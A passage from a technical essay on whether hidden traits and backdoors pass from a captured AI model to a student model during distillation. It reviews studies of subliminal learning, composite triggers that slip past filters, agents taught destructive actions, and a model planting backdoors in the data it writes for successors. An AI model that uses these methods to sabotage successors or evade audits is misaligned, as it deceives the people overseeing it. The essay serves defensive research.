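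The greatest danger is that the trusted student and the captured model share an ancestor without the holder knowing. If the rival and the holder both started from the same open-weight model, the two models have the same initialization. Li and colleagues' results suggest that closely related models are also the best at passing on skills, so a holder who picks the student that learns fastest may pick the one most likely to pick up the teacher's traits.

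### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why unrelated examples can carry a trait at all. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, θ. The teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount *d*, while the student stays at θ. Let *f*(θ) be the network's outputs on the inputs that the holder will use for distillation. The Jacobian *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small *d*, the teacher's outputs therefore differ from the student's by

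*f*(θ + *d*) − *f*(θ) ≈ *Jd*

The student now learns to imitate the teacher by reducing the squared difference between their outputs. The gradient of half that squared difference, which is the direction that would increase it fastest, is −*J*ᵀ*Jd*. A training step goes the opposite way, so with a step size of η the student's weights change by

*s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*

To find out whether this takes the student towards the teacher, we take the inner product of the two changes:

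*d*·*s* = η *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η |*Jd*|²

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless *Jd* is zero, in which case it doesn't move. The derivation holds for any inputs, including ones unrelated to what the teacher learned. It also holds for the KL divergence, which puts an extra matrix between *J*ᵀ and *J*, because that matrix can't make the product negative.

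Behaviour comes in if the teacher's change was itself a small training step that reduced some loss *L*, such as a measure of how rarely it names owls. Then *d* = −α∇*L* for some step size α, and the student's imitation step changes *L* by about

∇*L*·*s* = −(η/α) |*Jd*|²

This is zero or negative, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers will name owls at least as often as before.

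The theorem is about the teacher's change as a whole, so a single weight can still move in the opposite direction from the teacher's. Suppose the network has two weights and one output, with *d* = (3, 1) and *J* = (1, −2). Then *Jd* = 3 − 2 = 1, and the student moves in the direction (1, −2). The inner product with *d* is 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive, yet the second weight moves away from the teacher's. If some separate trait depended only on that weight, the student would end up with less of it. A captured model has learned a huge number of things, so even if the theorem applied, the holder couldn't use it to predict which of them the student would pick up.

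The theorem also gives no minimum size for the effect, because |*Jd*|² can be as small as you like. It covers only the first step, after which the student has new weights and a new Jacobian, and the argument no longer guarantees progress towards the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the theorem as a local result, valid near the shared starting point. As a teacher moves away from that point, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal, but farther away the student may recover a smaller share of the change. The rival's training will have moved a captured model very far from its starting point.

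The derivation fails at its first line if the two models have different starting points. The difference between their outputs then reflects everything that distinguishes the models, and if their architectures differ, *d* is undefined. The theorem gives no reason to expect transfer when the starting points differ, but it doesn't rule it out.

### Hundreds of slight pushes

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) examined what happens after the first training step. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image set. It has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match only the teacher's three spare outputs, on images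 of random noise. Although it never trained on images of digits, it identified an average of 55% of them correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

At each of the roughly 300 training steps, the researchers compared the gradient for imitating the spare outputs with the gradient for reading digits. The two agreed slightly on 78% of the steps. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. When the researchers removed the part of each step that would have improved digit reading, the student's accuracy at reading digits fell to 10%, but it learned the spare outputs as well as before, so the slight agreement was causing the transfer. A holder can't use the same method to block a hidden goal, because calculating the part to remove requires a measure of the trait.

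*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) traces the effect in this network to the shared starting weights. The teacher's training doesn't change the last-layer weights for the spare outputs, and the student starts with the same ones. The student can therefore match the spare outputs by developing hidden layers like the teacher's, which also help it read digits.

### Explanations for language models

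A student language model trains on sampled text instead of the teacher's exact outputs, and does so for many steps, so researchers have looked for more specific explanations. Amir Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions in its last layer, so it can't adjust every token's probability independently. Raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of "087". A teacher that favours owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learns to write "087" would become more likely to write "owl". In support of this, Zur and colleagues found that just putting "087" in a prompt could make a model favour owls.

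Some of the connections between the numbers and the traits may be ordinary associations. Sztyber-Betley told Dziennik.pl that the teacher that liked owls often wrote 121, and plate 121 of Audubon's *The Birds of America* shows a snowy owl. A teacher that liked eagles wrote 747, the number of a Boeing airliner. But other language models have also been trained on text about Audubon and Boeing, so if such associations explained most of the transfer, traits should pass easily between model families.

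Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still passed to students trained only on tokens that were not entangled with it. They traced the signal to a small number of divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different favourites would have written different numbers. Leaving these out of the training loss removed most of the transfer. These results are strong evidence that entanglement is not the full explanation, but they don't explain why learning one number instead of another would make a student prefer owls.

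The most complete answer so far is a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, calculated two of them:

*v*(teacher) = average activations with the trait instruction − average activations with a neutral one

*v*(student) = average activations after fine-tuning − average activations before it

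The student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. Students trained on ordinary numbers showed almost no such alignment. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared, even though the instruction was still there. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the trait.

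The vectors also help predict which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals and found that students mostly picked up the ones that the teacher's vector could induce directly in the original model, with a correlation of 0.75. Four animals couldn't be induced this way at all, and none of them passed to a student.

This explanation also accounts for why the base model matters. Adding a vector for "cat" makes a model talk about cats, but it also has side effects on unrelated outputs, such as which numbers the model tends to produce. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the side effects, and a student with the same network can learn the vector from them. The side effects differ between networks. Consistent with this, the vectors that Blank and colleagues took from the OLMo model made it worse at predicting numbers that a Qwen teacher with the same trait had written.

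These findings partly fit together. Divergence tokens may introduce the signal, slight gradient agreement may let it build up, and the vector may be the result. But the theorem and the MNIST experiments predict that plain gradient descent, the simplest kind of training, should pass on a trait. Cloud and colleagues got transfer in a small network with a single step of plain gradient descent. In language models, Blank and colleagues got transfer only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. Plain gradient descent brought the training loss about as low without passing on the trait. Blank and colleagues think a few weights with very large gradients mask the signal. That would be consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a direction but no particular size. Another group reported that plain gradient descent does work after some tuning, but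 Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this.

Training on numbers may shift a model's preferences even without a teacher. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used numbers from an ordinary random number generator. They estimated how much each number in the training set would push a model towards a chosen animal, then used those estimates to exclude some numbers from the loss. This changed the model's stated favourite. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between copies trained by the same recipe from different random starts. The link between numbers and animals seems to lie in the student's own network, and a teacher's habits seem to happen to select the right numbers. That would explain why people can't find a message in the data. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier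 to distinguish a panda teacher's numbers from a control's, it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

### How fragile is it?

Most experiments on open models fine-tune the student with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W*, the result is

*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

where *A* and *B* are thin matrices, *r* is the rank and α sets the strength of the correction. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change all 16 million entries independently, while a correction of rank 8 has only 64,000 trainable numbers.

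Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. In Qwen, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Blank and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning didn't increase the preference in any of three models, although the student sometimes still learned a faint version of the vector.

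The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, starting each input with a line identifying the model as ChatGPT. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named wolves 97.9% of the time with the same line, 13.0% with no such line, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual line. For students trained with Qwen's usual line, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect.

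The evidence is too narrow for the holder to rely on full fine-tuning to prevent transfer. Both groups mainly used lists of numbers and about 10,000 examples, and Dong and colleagues' results suggest that more data makes a real difference. Transfer doesn't require a low rank in principle, since it occurred in Kitkana and Arora's digit reader when all the weights were trained. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI has not disclosed how that service worked. The dependence on wording also makes transfer harder to detect, because a student that shows a trait only under one opening line will pass an audit that uses a different one.

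The September 2026 reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the basic effect in Qwen, though its strength varied somewhat between animals. They then tried new traits, a new task and another model. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than those for animals. A student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Traits passed less strongly through chess moves than through numbers. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral model. Some Qwen students became less likely than the control to name their teacher's favoured animal, including those whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs and tigers.

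Training also reduced the share of answers in which Qwen students of animal teachers simply named one favourite, as asked, from about 99% to about 50%. A holder might notice that something was wrong without knowing what. The reproduction tested only preferences, so it doesn't confirm the misalignment results. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the original GPT-4.1 experiments because the company has withdrawn the fine-tuning service.

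Researchers also disagree about which models are susceptible. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, while Blank and colleagues did. Differences in how they measure the effect may be part of the reason. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured changes in the probability of each possible answer, which can reveal shifts too small to change the model's usual reply. They found consistent patterns of transfer in five models, including Llama 3.1 and an older Mistral model.

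### From owls to goals

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that a favourite animal is a very simple trait, and students may not acquire even that preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers instructed to love cats with teachers instructed to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named cats in 42% of their answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Training seems to have made cats more prominent without passing on the teacher's attitude. When an image generator used a cat student to interpret its prompts, the share of cats among its pictures of "My favorite cute creature" also rose, by about nine percentage points.

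Attitudes did make a difference for some other traits. Students named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time when their teachers loved it, but only 3% of the time when their teachers hated it.

Students may also pick up a trait related to the intended one. In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own in 75% of cases. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

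A long-term goal needs more structure than this. It has to specify what the model is trying to achieve, whether it is for or against something, and what to do in different circumstances, including when to hide. A single vector added at every position shifts the model the same way in all circumstances, so it is hard to see how it could carry a plan to behave well until some opportunity arises. Unfortunately, it could easily carry a general leaning, such as a preference for the rival's materials or, judging by the evil teacher, a broad tendency towards malice. The owl experiments are a reasonable guide to how such leanings would pass to the student.

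The closest evidence on more complex traits comes from Prasanna and colleagues. Their teachers were 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each given a different secret "quirk" and then trained to deny it. One quirk was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers asked each teacher ordinary chat questions and trained a copy of the original Llama on its answers, using the teacher's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. In early tests, training on these probabilities had passed on more of the quirks than training on text alone.

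When pressed about hidden goals, the students described the right quirk 65% of the time on average, measured at the point in training where each did so most often. The teachers described it 22% of the time. Students of an ordinary teacher almost never described 12 of the 14 quirks, though they sometimes falsely described a goal resembling one of the other two. Deleting every answer that visibly displayed a quirk from the training data made no significant difference. One quirk was to become more enthusiastic over a long conversation, which can't appear in a single answer, yet students trained only on single answers described it more than 80% of the time.

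These quirks are much closer to what a holder fears than a fondness for owls, and some of them passed to the students in specific detail. However, the experiment measured whether the students confessed to the quirks. The teachers had learned their quirks from documents describing a fictional model that had them, so the students may have learned to describe themselves as having the quirks without acquiring the matching motives. The teachers were also only lightly fine-tuned versions of the student. When the student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a different base, it confessed 18% of the time, less often than the teachers did. Prasanna and colleagues add that nobody has built a test model that reliably and strategically evades audits, so it is still unknown whether such a goal would pass to a student.

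### Agents that learned to destroy

A student's actions matter more to a holder than its reports about itself. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* tested whether a habit of deleting things passes from one agent to another. Jacob Dang, Brian Xie and Omar Younis first trained a Llama model on 150 tasks that called for actions such as deleting a file or closing an account. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks such as listing directories. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe". That left between 64 and 245 plans, depending on the run, to train the student.

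The student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could destroy something or choose a milder action such as archiving it. In the simpler version, the student wrote a plan that nobody carried out. In the other version, it worked for up to eight turns in a simulated system, could investigate before acting, and saw the results of its actions.

They also trained two control students. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the destructive teacher, but with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

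| Model | Destructive first choice, plan only | Destructive first choice, simulation | Simulated tasks ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the effect in the first column did not come from the teacher's habit. All the trained teachers wrote terse plans that immediately committed to one action, and students that copied this style sometimes committed to a destructive one. When the students could investigate before acting, the controls behaved much like the original model, but the destructive teacher's student still chose destruction first about five times as often as the better-matched control.

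The results varied widely between training runs. In the plan-only test, three students trained the same way chose destruction first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials, so a holder who trained one student and found it safe might have been lucky. The effect also appeared in larger Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three students fell well below the original model, so it is hard to tell how much the different base model protected the student.

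Nobody knows how the habit passed to the students. A language model that reviewed 1,200 of the filtered plans found only one to remove, and students trained without that plan were no safer on average. The destructive teacher's remaining plans used more cautious tools than those of the better-matched control, so a student that copied them directly should have become more careful. The filtering itself may explain part of the transfer. The filter discarded far more of the destructive teacher's plans than of the controls', and more on some tasks than on others, so the remaining selection could reflect the habit even though each plan was harmless. That can't be the full explanation, because the habit also passed in the larger models, where the filter discarded few plans.

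Like most of the other language-model experiments, this one used LoRA, so it doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have prevented the transfer. The student performed about as well as before on standard tests. It nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction, which suggests it had picked up a bad default for unclear situations rather than an aim it would pursue against instructions. But agents constantly meet unclear situations, and nobody can write a prohibition for every one. Students did not pick up the destructive habit from a teacher that showed it only after a trigger phrase, although that teacher had learned the habit less strongly.

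## Whether backdoors pass to the student

Unlike a trait, which leaves traces in much of what a teacher writes, a backdoor may leave none in answers to ordinary prompts, because the teacher behaves normally until the trigger appears.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example, a model trained to answer questions like "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, the researchers put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and trained the model to agree with the user instead. If a user suggests Quito, the finished model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes before the question. It gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, as it would without the backdoor, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor.

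An ideal backdoor can't reach a student through ordinary prompts. Let *T*₀(*v* | *x*) be the probability that the model gave to token *v* after text *x* before its backdoor training, and *T*(*v* | *x*) the probability afterwards. If that training changed nothing on text without the trigger, then

*T*(*v* | *x*) = *T*₀(*v* | *x*) for every token *v* and every *x* without the trigger

All three distillation losses use nothing from the teacher except these probabilities or text sampled from them, so on untriggered text the student gets the same training from the backdoored model as from a clean one. In the theorem on subliminal learning, this is the case where *Jd* is zero and the student's weights don't change. The backdoor can pass only if some of the training text contains the trigger or the backdoor training slightly changed the teacher's behaviour on text without it.

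Backdoors could come from three sources. The former owner may have left one in the captured model, someone may have put a trigger into the holder's distillation prompts, or the captured model may plant a new backdoor through its answers.

### Backdoors already in the captured model

The former owner may not know that its model has a backdoor. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, describes how "Pliny the Liberator" gave DeepSeek-R1 a basic backdoor by putting malicious text in public code repositories. Outsiders who do this can't control whether their text survives filtering or has the effect they want. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which studied backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions, found that larger models were more susceptible in every set-up tested. The holder's own base model probably learned from much of the same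 public text, so a trusted student could have the same backdoor before distillation starts.

A former owner who plants a backdoor can make it triggered by a broader condition than a fixed phrase. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studied models that secretly serve the interests of a particular person or organisation. The more often ordinary prompts meet the condition, the more the backdoor behaves like a trait, and the more likely it is to appear in the student's training data.

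*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, by Jonibek Mansurov and colleagues, compared how well different channels pass on a backdoor with a fixed trigger. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen teacher with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma teacher with 4 billion on up to 1,000 examples. In about half of these, the instruction contained a trigger and the answer was always the same refusal. They tried four triggers, one at a time: an invented word, two five-digit numbers, and a combination of several common words. When the prompt contained any of these triggers, the teachers refused at least 98.5% of the time.

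Each teacher had two students. One started as the same model without the backdoor, and the other was a smaller model from the same family. The students trained on the teacher's responses to 3,000 prompts, which either asked it to continue a list of numbers or came from Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions. They learned either from the text alone or from the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens. The table gives the average share of triggered prompts that the students refused.

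| Training | Composite trigger | All four triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Text, number lists | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Text, ordinary instructions | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Probabilities, number lists | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Probabilities, ordinary instructions | 57.5% | 31.0% |

Students that learned from text refused about as rarely as models with no distillation. Students that learned from probabilities on ordinary instructions often inherited the backdoor. Their rate for the composite trigger ranged from 19% in the small Qwen student to 85.5% in the larger Gemma one, and the average for the other three triggers was about 22%. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the percentages could easily change, but the gap between the two kinds of student is far too wide to be chance.

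A search for the teacher's exact refusal sentence found it in none of the students' answers, even those from the student that refused 85.5% of the time. Some refusals gave an invented reason instead. When asked for a database query in a prompt that contained the made-up word "BadMagic", one student replied that it couldn't use "BadMagic" because the word isn't valid in the query language SQL. A reviewer could easily mistake this for a sensible objection.

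### Why most triggers stay behind

Before that study, De Muri, Vero and colleagues had tested six existing backdoors that make a Llama 2 model comply with harmful requests (*Pay Attention to the Triggers*, 2025). They distilled each backdoored model into a clean Llama 2 using the full probabilities and a popular set of public instructions. With the trigger present, the students complied with less than 6% of harmful requests, at most three percentage points more than without it.

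That result is a little less reassuring than it looks, because five of the six backdoors worked only 10–37% of the time in the teachers, so the teachers had little to pass on. But the sixth worked 93% of the time, and its student complied with only 2% of triggered requests. De Muri and colleagues' explanation is that people who make backdoors choose rare triggers to avoid activating the backdoors by accident. At most about 1% of the instructions contained any of the trigger words, so the student saw almost nothing connected with the backdoor.

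A composite trigger avoids this problem because its words are common individually but rarely appear together. The teacher almost never shows the full behaviour during distillation, but each word on its own makes that behaviour slightly more likely. Suppose any one of the words raises the probability of a refusal from 0.1% to 0.3%, and 1,000 of the holder's prompts contain one. The teacher's text will then include about three refusals on those prompts instead of one, and a filter will probably delete them. A student that learns from the teacher's probabilities is trained on the increase in all 1,000 prompts.

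With composite triggers, up to about 60% of triggered harmful requests succeeded against the students. De Muri and colleagues also tested a harmless backdoor that makes the model answer in French. A Llama 3 student answered in French 63% of the time with the trigger and 2% without it. The backdoor often passed to the student even when the researchers designed the trigger for a different set of prompts than the one used for distillation, but triggers designed for mathematics prompts passed poorly to students trained on other subjects.

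Full fine-tuning and a different base model for the student both seem to weaken subliminal learning, but neither stopped the French backdoor. Full fine-tuning passed it on about as well as LoRA did, and a Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher answered in French on 69% of triggered prompts and 3% of others. The harmful-request backdoor did not pass properly between these two models. The Mistral student complied with about 21% of harmful requests with or without the trigger, so it had become less safe in general.

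The rival can design such a trigger only if it expects someone to distil its model and can guess roughly which prompts they will use. A company whose weights were stolen may never have considered this, but a rival that released a model as bait would have. In either case, the holder can avoid most of the risk by training the student only on the text of the answers, though the student will learn more slowly.

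### Enough text can carry a backdoor

Training on text alone does not fully protect the student from backdoors. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt gave a female name and in English otherwise. They then had the teachers continue lists of numbers, and trained students from the same base model on these continuations. The students' training data contained no names or French.

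Three students learned from the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 lists. On average, they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, with individual students ranging from 15% to 39%. They never did so on prompts with a male name or no name. They also answered in French to female names that were not in the teacher's training, so they had learned a general condition.

Another student, trained only on the text of the lists, needed about 3.4 million training examples before it answered in French at all. Its rate of French answers to prompts with a female name then reached 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. The dataset of 4.5 million lists was 50 times as large as the one with probabilities, and 1,500 times as large as the one Mansurov and colleagues used. This result fits a slight leak, because each sampled token gives noisy information about the teacher's probabilities, and a very large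 sample averages out the noise.

A holder could easily exceed that amount of data. Each list has at most ten new numbers, so 4.5 million lists contain at most a few hundred million tokens, far fewer than the five billion in a million long worked solutions.

However, the set-up was unusually favourable to transfer. For the students that learned from probabilities, the researchers kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the backdoored teacher. They also limited LoRA to the attention layers. When they applied LoRA of the same rank to all layers, the students answered in French at most 1% of the time. All the backdoor students had the same base model as their teachers. In a separate test, an improvement in counting letters passed between copies of one model but not to a model with a different base.

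The text-only experiment also shows that a single steering vector can encode a simple condition. That teacher's backdoor came from one vector added to its activations at the end of each prompt, and its student still answered in French only after female names. A plan to behave well until some opportunity arises would need a much more complex condition.

### Does knowledge pass where backdoors don't?

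The holder wants a channel that passes on knowledge but blocks backdoors. Mansurov and colleagues present text as close to this. They fine-tuned other teachers on questions from two science benchmarks, distilled them through the same four channels, and concluded that knowledge of the benchmarks passed through all four, including lists of numbers.

The evidence from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-choice questions, is weak. Students trained on the text of number lists gained 3.2 percentage points on average, or about six questions. The students had scored 24–29% before distillation, roughly what guessing would give, and a score in that range has a standard error of about three points. One Gemma student's score fell slightly when it learned from probabilities on number lists.

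Part of the gain was also unrelated to the benchmark. As a control, the researchers distilled the smaller Qwen student from a clean teacher that had not trained on the questions. On number lists, the clean teacher raised the student's score by two points and the benchmark-trained teacher raised it by three to three and a half, a difference of only two or three questions. On ordinary instructions, the clean teacher gave no improvement and the benchmark-trained teacher raised the score by three and a half to five points. This difference of eight to ten questions is more convincing.

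ARC-Challenge, a school science test with about 1,170 questions, provides better evidence. The smaller Qwen student gained 5.5 to 7.3 points across the four channels, while its score changed by between −2.6 and +2.0 points with a clean teacher. But the smaller Gemma student gained almost nothing, even though it had plenty of room to improve and its teacher scored nearly 11 points higher. The benchmark teachers had also practised giving single-letter answers in the test's exact format, so some of the Qwen gain may be skill with the format.

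Benchmark knowledge therefore seems to pass through ordinary text in some models, and perhaps through number lists in the Qwen family. A holder has no reason to extract chemistry through number lists, because ordinary worked solutions contain the knowledge explicitly, and ordinary text passed on almost none of the backdoor in these experiments.

### Triggers in the prompts

All of this assumes that the holder's prompts don't contain the trigger. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, studied what happens when some of them do. They used teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing "tq". They distilled each into a smaller model from the same family on 3,000 prompts, 5% of which contained the trigger. The trigger was at the end of the prompt in half of the experiments and at a random place between words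 in the other half.

A student that refuses on "tq" may have learned the backdoor, or it may refuse whenever a prompt contains something odd. To separate these, the researchers also tested six other two-letter strings, such as "zx" and "qv". With *A* for the refusal rate on the real trigger and *C*₁ to *C*₆ for the rates on the other strings, selectivity is

*S* = *A* − (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*₆) ÷ 6

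A selectivity of 1 means that the model always refuses on the trigger and never on the other strings. The Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of prompts with the trigger and 51% of prompts with another string, a selectivity of 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of −0.03. The students refused about as often on another string as on the trigger, and they refused 12% of prompts with no string, so the 16% does not suggest that they inherited part of the backdoor.

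The researchers then trained students without a teacher. They used the same prompts, pairing the clean ones with human-written answers and the 150 triggered ones with the fixed refusal.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student with no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
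| Llama, end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students without a teacher learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled ones. The 150 examples were enough to teach it, and nothing else about the teacher made much difference. Because the distilled Llama students learned the trigger string from the examples, they could be far more selective than their teachers, which often refused on the wrong strings too.

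The small Qwen student needed the teacher, mostly for its clean answers. When the student trained on the text of the teacher's answers without the probabilities, its selectivity was 0.40. The student with no teacher trained on the same triggered examples, so the improvement must have come from the 2,850 clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small model finds text from its own family easier to imitate than human writing, leaving it more capacity to learn the unusual examples.

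A student's backdoor can also be more sensitive than its teacher's to where the trigger appears in the prompt. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end refused 44–89% of prompts that had it in the middle, while their students refused only 10–14%. A holder who knew the trigger but tested it in the wrong position could conclude that the student had no backdoor.

When none of the prompts contained the trigger, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. With 60 triggered prompts, Qwen students barely reacted to a trigger at the end of the prompt, and with 150 they learned the backdoor. Every experiment used 3,000 prompts, so the results don't show whether the number of triggered prompts or their share matters. If the number matters, 150 could be enough among a million prompts, and a random check of 1,000 prompts would have only about a 14% chance of including at least one.

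An outsider could get triggers into a public collection of prompts. The holder could also introduce them by accident if it takes its prompts from training examples that the captured model writes out. If the former owner used such examples to install a backdoor, some of the prompts may contain the trigger, and the student would then be trained on the captured model's responses to it.

Searching the text for known triggers doesn't rule out every form of poisoning. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models a secret response to a secret prompt using training data that contained neither. They poisoned fewer than 0.005% of the training tokens, but they had to calculate those tokens by gradient-based optimisation, and they trained the models from scratch. A captured model therefore couldn't do this just by answering questions.

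### Censorship in DeepSeek's students

DeepSeek-R1 offers a test outside the laboratory, because it restricts its answers on certain political subjects and DeepSeek has released six smaller models distilled from it. A restricted topic works much like a trigger, except that people set it off without meaning to. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other companies' models did not treat as harmful. R1 usually skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China.

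The six students censored only 0.15–0.30% of the same prompts, or about 15 to 30 each. Most of the censored prompts were about the Tiananmen Square massacre. In one case, the student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then refused to answer. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored answers may have been among the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for distillation.

To test how many such answers it would take to pass on the censorship, they trained a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added censored answers about Taiwan. With ten of these, the student censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When the ten examples were plain refusals instead of stock answers, the rate was 98.5%. Scores on mathematics and science tests changed little, so a holder who looked only at those would not notice the censorship. It also spread to other Chinese political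 subjects.

These numbers are consistent with the laboratory results, since the behaviour mostly didn't pass to the student when the training data avoided the subject and passed very easily when it didn't. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) is harder to reconcile with this. It reports strong refusal by DeepSeek on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and the models it examined include the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, for which Naseh and colleagues found a censorship rate of 0.25%. A difference in method may explain the disagreement. Naseh and colleagues counted censored answers to a fixed list of questions, while the other study searched for forbidden topics, partly by writing the start of the model's reasoning.

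A subtler behaviour may have passed as well. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject. According to eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*, about 19% of R1's programs had vulnerabilities when the prompt was neutral, and 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports largely the same pattern, often stronger, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama student.

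Probably few of DeepSeek's distillation examples involved Tibetan control systems, so this result doesn't fit the idea that such behaviour passes to the student only when the training data contains the subject. The pattern could be a side effect of a broader disposition that R1's political training created, and such dispositions pass more easily than backdoors. To settle this, researchers would need to run the same test on the original Llama model and on a Llama student of an uncensored teacher.

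The behaviour can also come from the student's base model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares the internal features of different models, found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both a DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3. Four of DeepSeek's six students started from earlier Qwen models. A holder should therefore test its base model on sensitive subjects before distillation, so that it can tell which behaviours came from the captured model.

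### Backdoors that the captured model plants

The captured model could also create a backdoor that it doesn't have itself. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), which classifies ways that AI systems might pursue their own aims, includes models that hide biases or backdoors in the training data they write for their successors. Anthropic uses its Claude models to generate training data for later ones, and considers the related risk that a current model could sabotage the next generation.

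It is harder for a captured model to plant a backdoor in the student through its answers than to have one itself. The captured model would have to infer that its answers will train another model, then use the same trigger and response in thousands of separate runs, with no memory of the others. This is still possible because a plan that depends only on the model's weights would be much the same in every run.

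The holder writes the prompts, so the captured model can't add a rare string to them. But it could give subtly bad advice whenever the prompts mention a particular subject, such as one class of catalysts. The Taiwan experiment suggests that a few dozen consistent answers might be enough to teach the student this behavior, though stock answers and refusals are easier to learn than subtly bad chemistry. In long worked solutions, the captured model also writes most of the text that the student learns to continue, so it could put an unusual phrase in its own reasoning and always follow it with the same mistake.

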